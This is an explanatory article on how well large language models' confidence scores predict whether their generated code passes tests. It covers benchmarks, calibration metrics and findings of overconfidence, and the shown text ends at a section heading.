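# Calibration of large language models on code-generation benchmarks

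## How confidence in generated code is measured, and on which benchmarks

Large language models can turn a plain-English description into a program, but the program may look right and still fail. A model can also supply a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the program is to be correct. Calibration is how closely these numbers match how often the programs work when run. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred programs a confidence of 0.7. Its confidence is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them work, but the model is overconfident if only forty do.

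Calibration is an old idea from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days that had a 70% forecast. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) applied it to code generation so that a development team could accept high-confidence code after a light review, check medium-confidence code carefully, and discard the rest or reword the request. This policy only makes sense if code given a confidence of 0.9 is correct about nine times in ten.

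### From a problem to a pass or a fail

Researchers judge each program using a benchmark, which for code is a collection of programming problems with tests. A test is an input and a check on what the program does with it, usually that it returns the right output. Software called a test harness sends each problem to the model, extracts the code from the reply and runs it against the tests. A program must pass every test, so one that fails a single test out of twenty counts as a failure, the same as one that crashes on its first line. Tests can miss errors, so a pass is evidence of correctness and not proof, but in nearly all of this research "correct" means "passed the tests".

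Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and argued for scoring generated code by whether it passes tests. Earlier evaluations scored code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, often with BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation. But many different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for passing and failing answers to the same problem, the two distributions overlapped heavily. They ran every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code away from the host machine and the network.

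The share of problems for which a model's single answer passes is its pass rate, which the literature writes as pass@1. Chen and colleagues defined a more general figure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. If c out of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain fraction of samples that pass. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. Spiess and colleagues drew one, with the randomness turned off, on the ground that busy developers typically look at just the first suggestion. Either way, calibration research works with individual programs, each of which has one confidence and one verdict.

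Some replies contain no program. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for ten answers to each of 1,055 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano often reached the limit while reasoning, before it wrote any code, and 5,246 of its 10,550 replies contained no program. Klassert excluded those replies, which is sensible for a study of finished programs but raises the pass rate. Nemotron's 4,641 passing replies are 44% of all its replies and 87.5% of those with a program. A confidence score that is well calibrated against one of these rates will appear badly calibrated against the other.

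### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The cheapest confidence measures come straight from the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. For a program of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average token probability is their mean, and the total probability is their product:

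average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

total = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Average token probability and total probability, the product of the token probabilities, respond differently to program length. If every token has probability 0.99, the average is 0.99 at any length, but the total is 0.37 for a 100-token program and 0.05 for a 300-token one. Neither is defined as the probability that the code works. The total is the model's probability of writing exactly this text, and since most problems have many correct solutions, a correct program can have a very low total. The average reflects how predictable the tokens were, and incorrect code can be very predictable.

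Chen and colleagues found early on that log-probability is better at picking out correct code when it is averaged over tokens, which adjusts for length, than when it is summed. They drew 100 samples per HumanEval problem from a version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% if the tests themselves were used to choose. Choosing by summed log-probability, which is the log of the whole sample's probability, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

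Two papers can report quite different average likelihoods for the same program, depending on the type of mean and the tokens included. Spiess and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which is what "average token probability" means here. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, use the geometric mean, the exponential of the mean log-probability. A single low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more. If nine tokens have probability 1 and a tenth has 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.79. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and found small but consistent improvements. Because recent models generate a long stretch of reasoning before the code, Campos and colleagues compared averages over the entire output, over the code alone and over the last stretch of tokens.

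The other common approach is verbalized confidence, in which a second prompt shows the model the problem and its own code and asks it to write the probability that the code is correct. This needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with models that a company offers only as a chat service. But models sometimes fail to produce a number, and Spiess and colleagues had to write extra logic for those cases.

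P(True) uses a second prompt to ask the model whether the code is correct, true or false, and takes the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. The model usually gives some probability to other words or spellings, so Spiess and colleagues also computed a normalized version that divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the raw confidence is 0.6 and the normalized confidence is 0.75. In both P(True) and verbalized confidence, the model judges the code by reading it, without running it or seeing the hidden tests.

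### Calibration and discrimination

Stated formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the programs with confidence p pass with frequency p. No finite experiment can check this directly, because few programs share exactly the same confidence. Researchers instead sort programs into groups of similar confidence, for instance ten groups of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and compare each group's mean confidence with its pass rate. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. With N programs in all and n_g of them in group g,

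ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |pass rate in g − mean confidence in g|

The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ of each program and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over programs of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. What counts as a low score otherwise depends on the pass rate. Someone who knows only that a model passes a share r of its problems, and who states r for every program, gets a Brier score of r(1 − r) without looking at any code. The skill score sets the actual result against that lazy forecast:

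skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / (r(1 − r))

A skill of 0 means the confidence scores are no better than always stating the overall pass rate, 1 is perfect, and a negative value means they are worse. Small values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the data journalists at FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for World Cup matches.

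All of these measures use the confidence value itself, whereas AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses only the order. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing program has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Some authors, including Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, instead measure whether failures get higher uncertainty, and the resulting number has the same meaning.

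For example, suppose a model writes ten programs, states a confidence of 0.9 for each, and seven pass. All ten fall into one group with a pass rate of 0.7, so ECE, which measures calibration, is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. Each pass contributes a squared error of 0.01 and each fail 0.81, which gives a mean, the Brier score, of 0.25. Forecasting the pass rate of 0.7 for every program would have scored 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so skill is (0.21 − 0.25) / 0.21, or about −0.19. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks passes above fails, is 0.5 because every program has the same confidence and every comparison is a tie.

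If every confidence is changed to 0.7, the gap closes and ECE falls to 0. The Brier score becomes 0.21, skill rises to 0, and AUROC stays at 0.5. The confidences are now perfectly calibrated, but a developer still can't use them to tell which three programs are broken.

The table adds two more ways in which a model might have scored the same ten programs.

| Confidence stated for the ten programs | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
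|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for the seven passes, 0.2 for the three fails | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 for five programs (four pass), 0.6 for the other five (three pass) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

If every passing program gets a confidence of 0.3 and every failing one gets 0.2, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is very poor. Anyone who took those numbers literally would discard all seven passing programs. The last row is closer to a useful but modest signal. It meets the weather service's threshold, but a passing program outranks a failing one only 62% of the time.

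Platt scaling is the standard repair for bad calibration. It passes the raw confidence p through a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters,

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × log p + b))

where a sets how steep the curve is and b shifts it. A researcher fits a and b to past programs whose verdicts are already known, then applies the curve to new ones. Spiess and colleagues fit it on four fifths of their data and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no program helped to set its own score.

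As long as a is positive, a single fitted curve keeps programs in the same order and so does not change AUROC. The results it can achieve depend on the original confidence scores. If passing programs score 0.3 and failing ones score 0.2, a steep curve moves the scores towards 1 and 0 respectively, which gives excellent results on every measure. If ten programs all score 0.9, the curve can only move them all to the same new score, such as 0.7.

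When raw confidence has little to do with correctness, rescaling fits a nearly flat curve. Every program then gets a confidence near the overall pass rate, and ECE is close to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and omit ECE from their rescaled results wherever the skill score is below 0.05. A low ECE reported without a skill score or an AUROC should be given very little weight.

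The importance of good ranking and of accurate probabilities depends on how the confidence scores are used. If a team can review only a tenth of its generated code, it needs a good ranking, and the absolute scores don't matter. A team that wants to merge anything with less than a 5% chance of failure needs accurate probabilities. Spiess and colleagues stress the second use because trustworthy probabilities allow several levels of review, while a ranking alone gives only a cut-off.

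Comparing Brier scores across benchmarks can also mislead, because the scores depend on the pass rate. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, passes 46.0% of the problems on MBPP+ and 6.5% of those on BigCodeBench. Giving every program a confidence equal to the benchmark's pass rate therefore yields a Brier score of 0.248 on MBPP+ and 0.061 on BigCodeBench. The second score looks four times better, but on both benchmarks this confidence gives no information about which programs are correct.

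### The four benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this research, and models write Python in all of them. The benchmarks differ in who wrote the problems, how many tests each program is run against, and what a program has to do to pass.

HumanEval, the smallest of the benchmarks, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released it in July 2021. The model sees a function's header and docstring (a comment describing what the function should do), often with an example or two, and has to write the body. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. The problems test language comprehension, algorithms and easy mathematics, and they compare some of them to simple software interview questions.

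Even so, the problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex's chance of passing with one sample was 0.9 on a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that undoes a cyclic scrambling of a string. An ideal confidence score would track these differences.

HumanEval's small size is a particular problem for measuring calibration. Splitting 164 programs evenly into ten confidence groups leaves about 16 in each. If a group's true pass rate is 70% and the stated confidence is exactly right, chance alone will still produce an average gap of about 0.09 between the stated confidence and the observed pass rate. Small differences in ECE between models on HumanEval therefore mean very little, and Spiess and colleagues warn that results on a set this small may not generalize.

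MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came out a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python write 974 problems, each with a short statement, a solution and three tests. The problems are for beginners, and the median solution is five lines long. In a sample of 100 problems, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists. A typical problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse.

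In the original format, the prompt includes all three tests that the model's code will be checked against. For their calibration study, Spiess and colleagues moved the description into a docstring, left out the tests, and dropped about 75 problems whose reference solutions failed, leaving 880.

Some of the crowdsourced problems were vague. One was to write a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", with no further detail. Austin and colleagues inspected and edited a subset by hand to produce a cleaner set of 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the cleaning raised their model's success rate from 63% to 79%, so unclear wording accounts for some of the failures on MBPP. They also divided the full set into 500 problems for testing, 374 for fine-tuning, 10 for use as examples in prompts and the rest for validation. "MBPP" in a study could therefore refer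 to any of several sets of problems.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have much the same problems as HumanEval and MBPP but many more tests. According to *FGIT* (2025), HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, and MBPP+ has 378 problems with 35 times as many tests as the originals. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, on which almost every model's pass rate is lower than on HumanEval. Newer calibration studies, such as Rathnasuriya and Yang's, tend to use the plus versions.

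*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is harder and continues to add problems. It collects them from three programming-contest sites and records each problem's contest date, to guard against testing models on problems they saw in training. The first version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024 (267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces), with about 17 tests each. The problems require algorithmic reasoning, since the program must read a precisely specified input, find the answer by a non-obvious method and print it. Thousands of contestants have already attempted the problems, which weeds out unclear statements.

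Jain and colleagues used AtCoder's hidden tests, which AtCoder makes available. LeetCode does not release its tests, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs to fit each problem's specification. For some recent problems, they added inputs on which earlier submissions had failed. They left out problems that accept more than one correct answer, because a simple comparison of outputs cannot grade them.

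Each problem also has a label of easy, medium or hard, based on the sites' own ratings. The "hard" label is relative, because the benchmark includes AtCoder problems only from the beginner contests and excludes any rated above 500. Harder problems were left out because the models of early 2024 scored close to zero on most contest problems.

The set of problems in LiveCodeBench changes between releases, so a pass rate on it, and any calibration figure that depends on that rate, needs a release or a range of dates next to it. The conference version of *LiveCodeBench* has over 600 problems, up to August 2024. The sixth release has 1,055. The reference site systems-analysis.ru dates those problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and lists the release as still the latest in July 2026. Hard problems made up 24% of the first version and 33% of the 1,055 that Klassert used.

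Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's independent leaderboard, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), with 90.52% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated. Klassert's study and that of Campos and colleagues use much smaller open-weight models, which produce more failures to study.

BigCodeBench, from June 2024, has 1,140 tasks that resemble everyday programming, where most of the work is calling existing libraries correctly. Rathnasuriya and Yang count 723 different function calls from 139 libraries in seven domains. According to the breakdown that Klassert reproduces, computation is the largest domain, with 63% of tasks using at least one library such as pandas or numpy, while 31% involve plotting or images and 8% involve networking. A task can draw on several domains.

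Human annotators created the tasks by expanding examples from an older benchmark, ODEX, in a back-and-forth with GPT-4, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024). *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that 20 human experts took part, that seven more cross-checked the tasks, and that average human performance is 97%. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task, which reach about 99% of the branches in the code (the alternative paths a program can take). That study uses a subset of 148 tasks designated as hard, which often require several function calls and reasoning across domains.

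Every BigCodeBench task comes in two forms. The Complete form gives a full docstring with parameters, return values and a worked example. The Instruct form shortens this to a brief request, closer to what someone would type into a chat window. Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, part of a UK government library of evaluation code, shows both forms of a task in which the function must generate random ages from 22 to 60 for employees in a department and return their mean, median and mode. Only the Complete form includes a sample call with its exact output.

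The missing examples affect the pass rate. Klassert cites a BigCodeBench finding that pass rates drop by an average of 8.5% from Complete to Instruct. Klassert also built a third form, which adds the execution examples back to the short request. This raised the share of passing answers from Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 47% to 59% on the same tasks. As with MBPP, the benchmark's name alone does not determine the pass rate that a confidence number has to match.

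### The other meaning of "calibrated"

The official BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by "(calibrated) Pass@1", a pass rate in which "calibrated" refers to an adjustment to the model's code before testing. EvalScope's *BigCodeBench*, the documentation for a separate tool that runs the benchmark, explains that its "calibrate" option adds the task's opening code, including imports and the function header, before the model's answer so that the function signatures match. The score doesn't use the model's confidence, so a high rank doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is accurate.

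## The view that a model's own confidence says little about whether its code works

On this view, a model's confidence scores for its code reflect how familiar the code looks and are a poor guide to what it does when it runs. The view developed as a correction to some early, fairly hopeful results.

### An encouraging start

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on HumanEval and on four kinds of non-programming question, including trivia and arithmetic. They used Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at writing them.

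The results for code were weaker. When the prompt contained no solved examples from the same task, P(True) tended to stay near 0.5 on every task, so it was badly calibrated, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged one helped a lot on short answers but less on programs. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues warned against giving much weight to small models' good Brier scores on HumanEval, since those models fail nearly every problem.

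Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the problem alone, whether they would solve it. They collected 8,000 Python functions from GitHub, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. A predictor trained only on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.687 on these functions, and one also trained on functions reached 0.881. No raw confidence score in the later research on code comes close to that. But the predictor needed thousands of problems with known outcomes, and it gives every answer to a problem the same score, so it can't distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly be learning which problems are hard for any model.

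### Why a wrong token can be an expected one

Language models are good at estimating the probability of the next token because they are trained to do it. Spiess and colleagues found Codex well calibrated when "correct" meant only that the next token matched the original code. This calibration need not extend to whether a whole program passes its tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang point out that next-token training does nothing to make confidence match the result of running the program, and that the usual pass-rate scoring gives a model no credit for declining to answer.

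The gap between a model's confidence and its code's correctness is wide because a single wrong token can ruin a program, a problem *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls "token fragility". A flipped operator or an off-by-one index can crash a program or silently change its output, whereas a wrong word in an essay usually leaves the meaning clear.

Averaging token probabilities can hide low confidence in the token that determines whether a program works. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99 but gives the one that matters, a comparison operator, only 0.6. The average is 0.986, compared with 0.99 if the operator had also been given 0.99.

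A measure based on just the least certain tokens would catch this case, but only because the model was uncertain. If similar code nearly always uses "less than", the model may give "less than" a probability of 0.99 in a problem that needs "less than or equal to", and the token probabilities would then give no sign of the error.

Spiess and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 completed a line of a real Python project with a known bug, at an average token probability of 91%. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two CodeLlama solutions to a problem that requires comparing every pair of elements in a list. One compares every pair and passes, while the other compares only neighbouring elements and fails, but the model's average confidence is about the same for both.

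Trying again should usually fix a failure caused by sampling an unlikely token. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this on MBPP+ with up to 50 attempts per problem. CodeLlama failed 204 of the 378 problems on its first attempt, and about 90 were still unsolved after 50. For DeepSeek-Coder, the number of unsolved problems fell from 128 to about 57. Some of the remaining problems may have faulty tests, but a large minority of failures seem to be mistakes the model makes every time. Resampling fixes more than half of the failures, so the argument from expected tokens applies to only some of them.

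### Raw confidence on five datasets

Spiess and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether confidence in generated code matches test results. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex, and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. The models wrote whole functions for HumanEval and MBPP, and completed single lines in 1,988 functions from DyPyBench, a dataset of 50 popular Python projects. They also tried to repair one-line bugs, 120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from SStubs. SStubs has no tests, so a repair there counted as correct only if it matched the original fix exactly.

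The table gives the skill scores for whole functions, before any rescaling. Always stating the model's overall pass rate would score zero. The last row uses only the number of characters in the answer.

| | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | CodeGen2, HumanEval | CodeGen2, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 65% | 72% | 47% | 62% | 23% | 29% |
| Total probability | −1.70 | −2.50 | −0.77 | −1.52 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
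| Average token probability | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.38 | −0.03 | −2.39 | −1.80 |
| P(True) | −0.47 | −0.64 | −0.47 | −1.06 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| P(True), normalized | +0.01 | −0.11 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −1.19 | −0.88 |
| Verbalized confidence | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.94 |
| Answer length only | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.77 | −1.35 | −1.14 | −0.58 |

Only one of the thirty scores that come from a model's confidence is above zero, at 0.01. For GPT-3.5, counting characters does about as well as average token probability.

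Average token probability almost always overestimates the chance that the code works, which hurts CodeGen2's calibration most because it fails the most problems. Total probability is far too low an estimate. On MBPP, it gives GPT-3.5 a Brier score of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 that a confidence of zero for every program would have given.

Normalizing P(True) can greatly improve or worsen the results. It raises GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from −0.47 to just above zero but lowers CodeGen2's from −0.38 to −1.19. A developer could not know in advance which version to trust.

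Across all five datasets, the ECE of the two token measures ranges from 0.09 to 0.73. P(True) sometimes has a much lower ECE, such as 0.02 for Codex on SStubs, but the skill score there is only 0.03. The best raw skill score in the main comparison is 0.05, for GPT-3.5's P(True) on the Defects4J repairs. That would meet the German weather service's minimum, but it was calculated from 120 bugs, of which GPT-3.5 fixed 23. After a closer analysis, Spiess and colleagues concluded that no measure was well calibrated on program repair.

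In the most quoted result, on line completion, only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 0.9 passed their tests, which is severe overconfidence. But GPT-3.5 and Codex each pass about 33% of the time on this dataset overall, so a high-confidence completion is still considerably more likely to pass than an average one. The result supports the claim that the raw probabilities are wrong, but not the stronger claim that they carry no information about whether the code works. Rescaling them does produce a small positive skill score.

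Spiess and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, with their test results, before asking it to judge a new one. With randomly chosen examples, its skill score on line completion fell from −0.15 to −0.29. With examples similar to the new completion, the score rose to 0.08, but this method requires a stock of already-tested code.

### Ranking passes above failures

Poor calibration would matter less if confidence still ranked working programs above broken ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether it does on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed 17 signals from the generated code. Some use the token probabilities, some measure how much several sampled programs differ, and two come from asking a language model to judge the program. They computed six more signals from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything.

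The table shows average token probability for passing and failing programs, followed by the AUROC of the best signal of each kind.

| Model and benchmark | Confidence, passes | Confidence, failures | Best AUROC, generated code | Best AUROC, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| OpenCoder, HumanEval+ | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.640 | 0.580 |
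| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.560 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.598 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.696 | 0.600 |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.660 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.629 | 0.620 |

The gap in confidence between passes and failures is around 0.01, while confidence within each group typically varies by two or three times that. The gap is statistically significant in six of the eight rows, so it is probably real, but it is too small to help much in judging any single program. On HumanEval+, the gap widens to between 0.035 and 0.06 when only the least confident tenth of the tokens is counted, but the spread within each group widens correspondingly. On BigCodeBench, two of the four models are more confident in their failures than in their passes.

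The best AUROC from the generated code ranges from 0.598 to 0.696. These figures overstate how well the signals work, because each is the best of 17, picked after seeing the results. The best signal also changes from row to row. OpenCoder fails only 36 HumanEval+ problems, so few that a useless signal would typically score about 0.05 above or below 0.5 by chance. The signals based on a language model's opinion of the program score between 0.506 and 0.631.

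The signal in the last column is computed before the model writes any code, so it can't reflect a particular bug. Yet for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, it beats all 17 signals that come from the finished program. At least in that case, much of what confidence measures may be the difficulty of the problem.

A model may hold information about whether its code works that doesn't reach its output. Rathnasuriya and Yang found a hint of this in hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes for each token. They measured roughly how many independent directions those numbers spread across. For CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, failing programs had a wider spread than passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. They present this as exploratory, and a difference between group averages may be of little use for catching individual failures. The finding is consistent with the trained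 predictor from 2022, which also used the model's internals and did far better than any raw score.

### What instruction tuning changes

Most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models on MBPP+ before and after this tuning. For one of them, OpenCoder, average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates passing programs from failing ones, went from 0.523 to 0.509, a change well within the margin of error.

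DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose after tuning, but its AUROC improved from 0.439 to 0.565. The base model had ranked failing programs above passing ones more often than not, and the tuned model more often ranked passing programs higher. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, 0.565 is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With two models and opposite results, the only safe conclusion is that a confidence threshold chosen for one version of a model may not work for the next.

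### What happens when a system acts on confidence

One simple way to use confidence is to accept only the programs the model is surest of. Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked each model's MBPP+ programs by average token probability. CodeLlama passes 46% of the problems overall, but 66% (25 of 38) in its most confident tenth. Qwen2.5-Coder passes 66% overall and 80% in its most confident quarter. These gains are useful, and they are the study's best evidence against the strongest form of this view. But a team that accepted CodeLlama's 38 surest programs without testing them would still have accepted 13 broken ones.

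OpenCoder is the most accurate of the four models on MBPP+, but its most confident answers are no more likely to pass than its answers overall. It passes 71% of all the problems, 71% of the tenth it is most confident about and 67% of the quarter it is most confident about. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is a better guide to whether its code works.

Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Rathnasuriya and Yang told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, warned them of a heavy penalty for mistakes, and allowed "I don't know" without penalty. In the example they print, the task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder didn't decline, and wrote a program that checks for the sum of two squares, which is close to a single wrong operator. The program fails on 7, which is 16 − 9 but isn't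 the sum of any two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang report the same pattern in the other models but don't say how often any of them declined.

A third option is to have the model try again when its confidence is low. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested this on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. It first compared five confidence methods on HumanEval by their correlation with passing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A method the paper calls multi-sample P(True) was clearly the best, with correlations of 0.84 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.30 for DeepSeek. The absolute correlations for verbalized confidence were 0.33, 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

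The name of the winning method, P(True), is misleading. Rakasi and colleagues define it as the share of several sampled programs that pass the benchmark's tests. The model does not judge its own code, so this measure has little in common with the P(True) that Kadavath and Spiess measured. A method that runs the tests will naturally predict their results well, and a developer who had those tests would hardly need a confidence score. The finding is therefore no evidence that models can assess their own code.

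For the retry experiment, Rakasi and colleagues used a signal that takes less compute, the output of a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. When the classifier's output indicated high uncertainty, the system generated a new program. This lowered the pass rate in five of six settings. They argue that the signal was too weak to pick out the real failures, so the system often replaced a correct program with a worse one.

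The losses are small in absolute terms. The HumanEval part used only 31 problems, so the drops of 3 to 10 percentage points amount to one to three programs. The BigCodeBench part, with 155 tasks, is a better test. Two models each solved five or six fewer tasks there, while the weakest model solved nine more. Retrying until the program passed the tests helped every model, which was inevitable because the same tests triggered the retries and decided the score.

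Rathnasuriya and Yang claim that none of these signals is good enough on its own to decide whether to trust a program, though they avoid calling uncertainty useless. The evidence on small models supports their claim.

### Are the models just too old or too small?

One objection is that none of these models is close to the current state of the art. GPT-3.5 and Codex are several generations old, and Rathnasuriya and Yang say their results may not carry over to larger commercial models. Tests on larger models give this objection only limited support.

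*Code Is More Than Text* covers five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of problems from APPS, an older collection from competitive-coding sites. The best method borrowed from research on ordinary text had an average AUROC of 0.696. With the smaller models, signals computed from the generated code reached 0.696 only in their best setting. Ranking therefore seems to improve somewhat with size, though the benchmarks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

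Another method in the same paper, based on token fragility, needs less computation. It averages the model's uncertainty at the five points in the program where it was least sure what to write next. For Qwen3-14B, this gave an AUROC of 0.813 on the easier APPS problems, 0.729 on HumanEval and only 0.570 on MBPP. The APPS result is good enough to be useful and shows that token probabilities can carry information about correctness, but the same model and method are barely better than guessing on MBPP.

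Wrong plans may explain the MBPP result. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B a correct plan in pseudocode, its pass rate on MBPP rose from 54% to 98%. Most of its failures there seem to come from choosing the wrong plan, and a model can assign high probability to its tokens while carrying out a wrong plan.

How well uncertainty predicts correctness also depends on which tokens are measured. Uncertainty over the code alone had an AUROC of 0.716, but uncertainty over the comments had an AUROC of 0.375, so the model tended to be less sure of its comments when the program was right. Averaging over all tokens mixes a useful signal with a misleading one. The paper does not measure calibration, so it does not show whether larger models' raw confidence scores match how often their code is correct.

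Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) measured the calibration of GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. The three models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks that involve security risks. All three were often overconfident, and they were worse at estimating whether their code worked than whether it was secure. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this may be because working correctly depends on complex behaviour when the program runs. The tasks are more specialized than those in the main benchmarks, but the study shows that overconfidence isn't limited to small open models.

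Some confidence signals can get worse as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers to each HumanEval problem and averaged the log of their total probability. Larger models found many different correct solutions and so gave each one a lower probability, which made this average a worse predictor of success.

The best evidence for the reply comes from newer models on other tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, asked models to predict the inputs or outputs of existing code. The calibration error of DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, was less than half that of DeepSeek-Chat, which does not. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *NeuroSym-Cal* that step-by-step reasoning makes uncertainty harder to estimate when a model writes code, a problem they call "confidence saturation".

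*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test separate from the code-generation benchmarks, shows how quickly calibration can improve. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly with a Brier score of 0.103, or a skill score of about 0.44. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a skill score of about −0.03, in the same range as GPT-3.5's better results on code. If calibration on code generation has improved similarly, the skill scores from 2024 badly understate what current models can do.

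## The view that confidence can be corrected with data

Confidence scores can be badly wrong and still be useful. Suppose code with a raw confidence of 0.9 passes half the time, and code with a raw confidence of 0.8 passes a quarter of the time. Anyone with a record of past results can replace 0.9 with 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.25, and the new numbers will be accurate as long as the pattern holds. On this view, bad raw calibration is mostly a problem of scale, which can be corrected by fitting the scores to past outcomes, and perhaps also to facts about the problem, such as its difficulty. This correction can only work if the scores or the facts differ in some way between programs that pass and programs that fail.

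### One curve for every program

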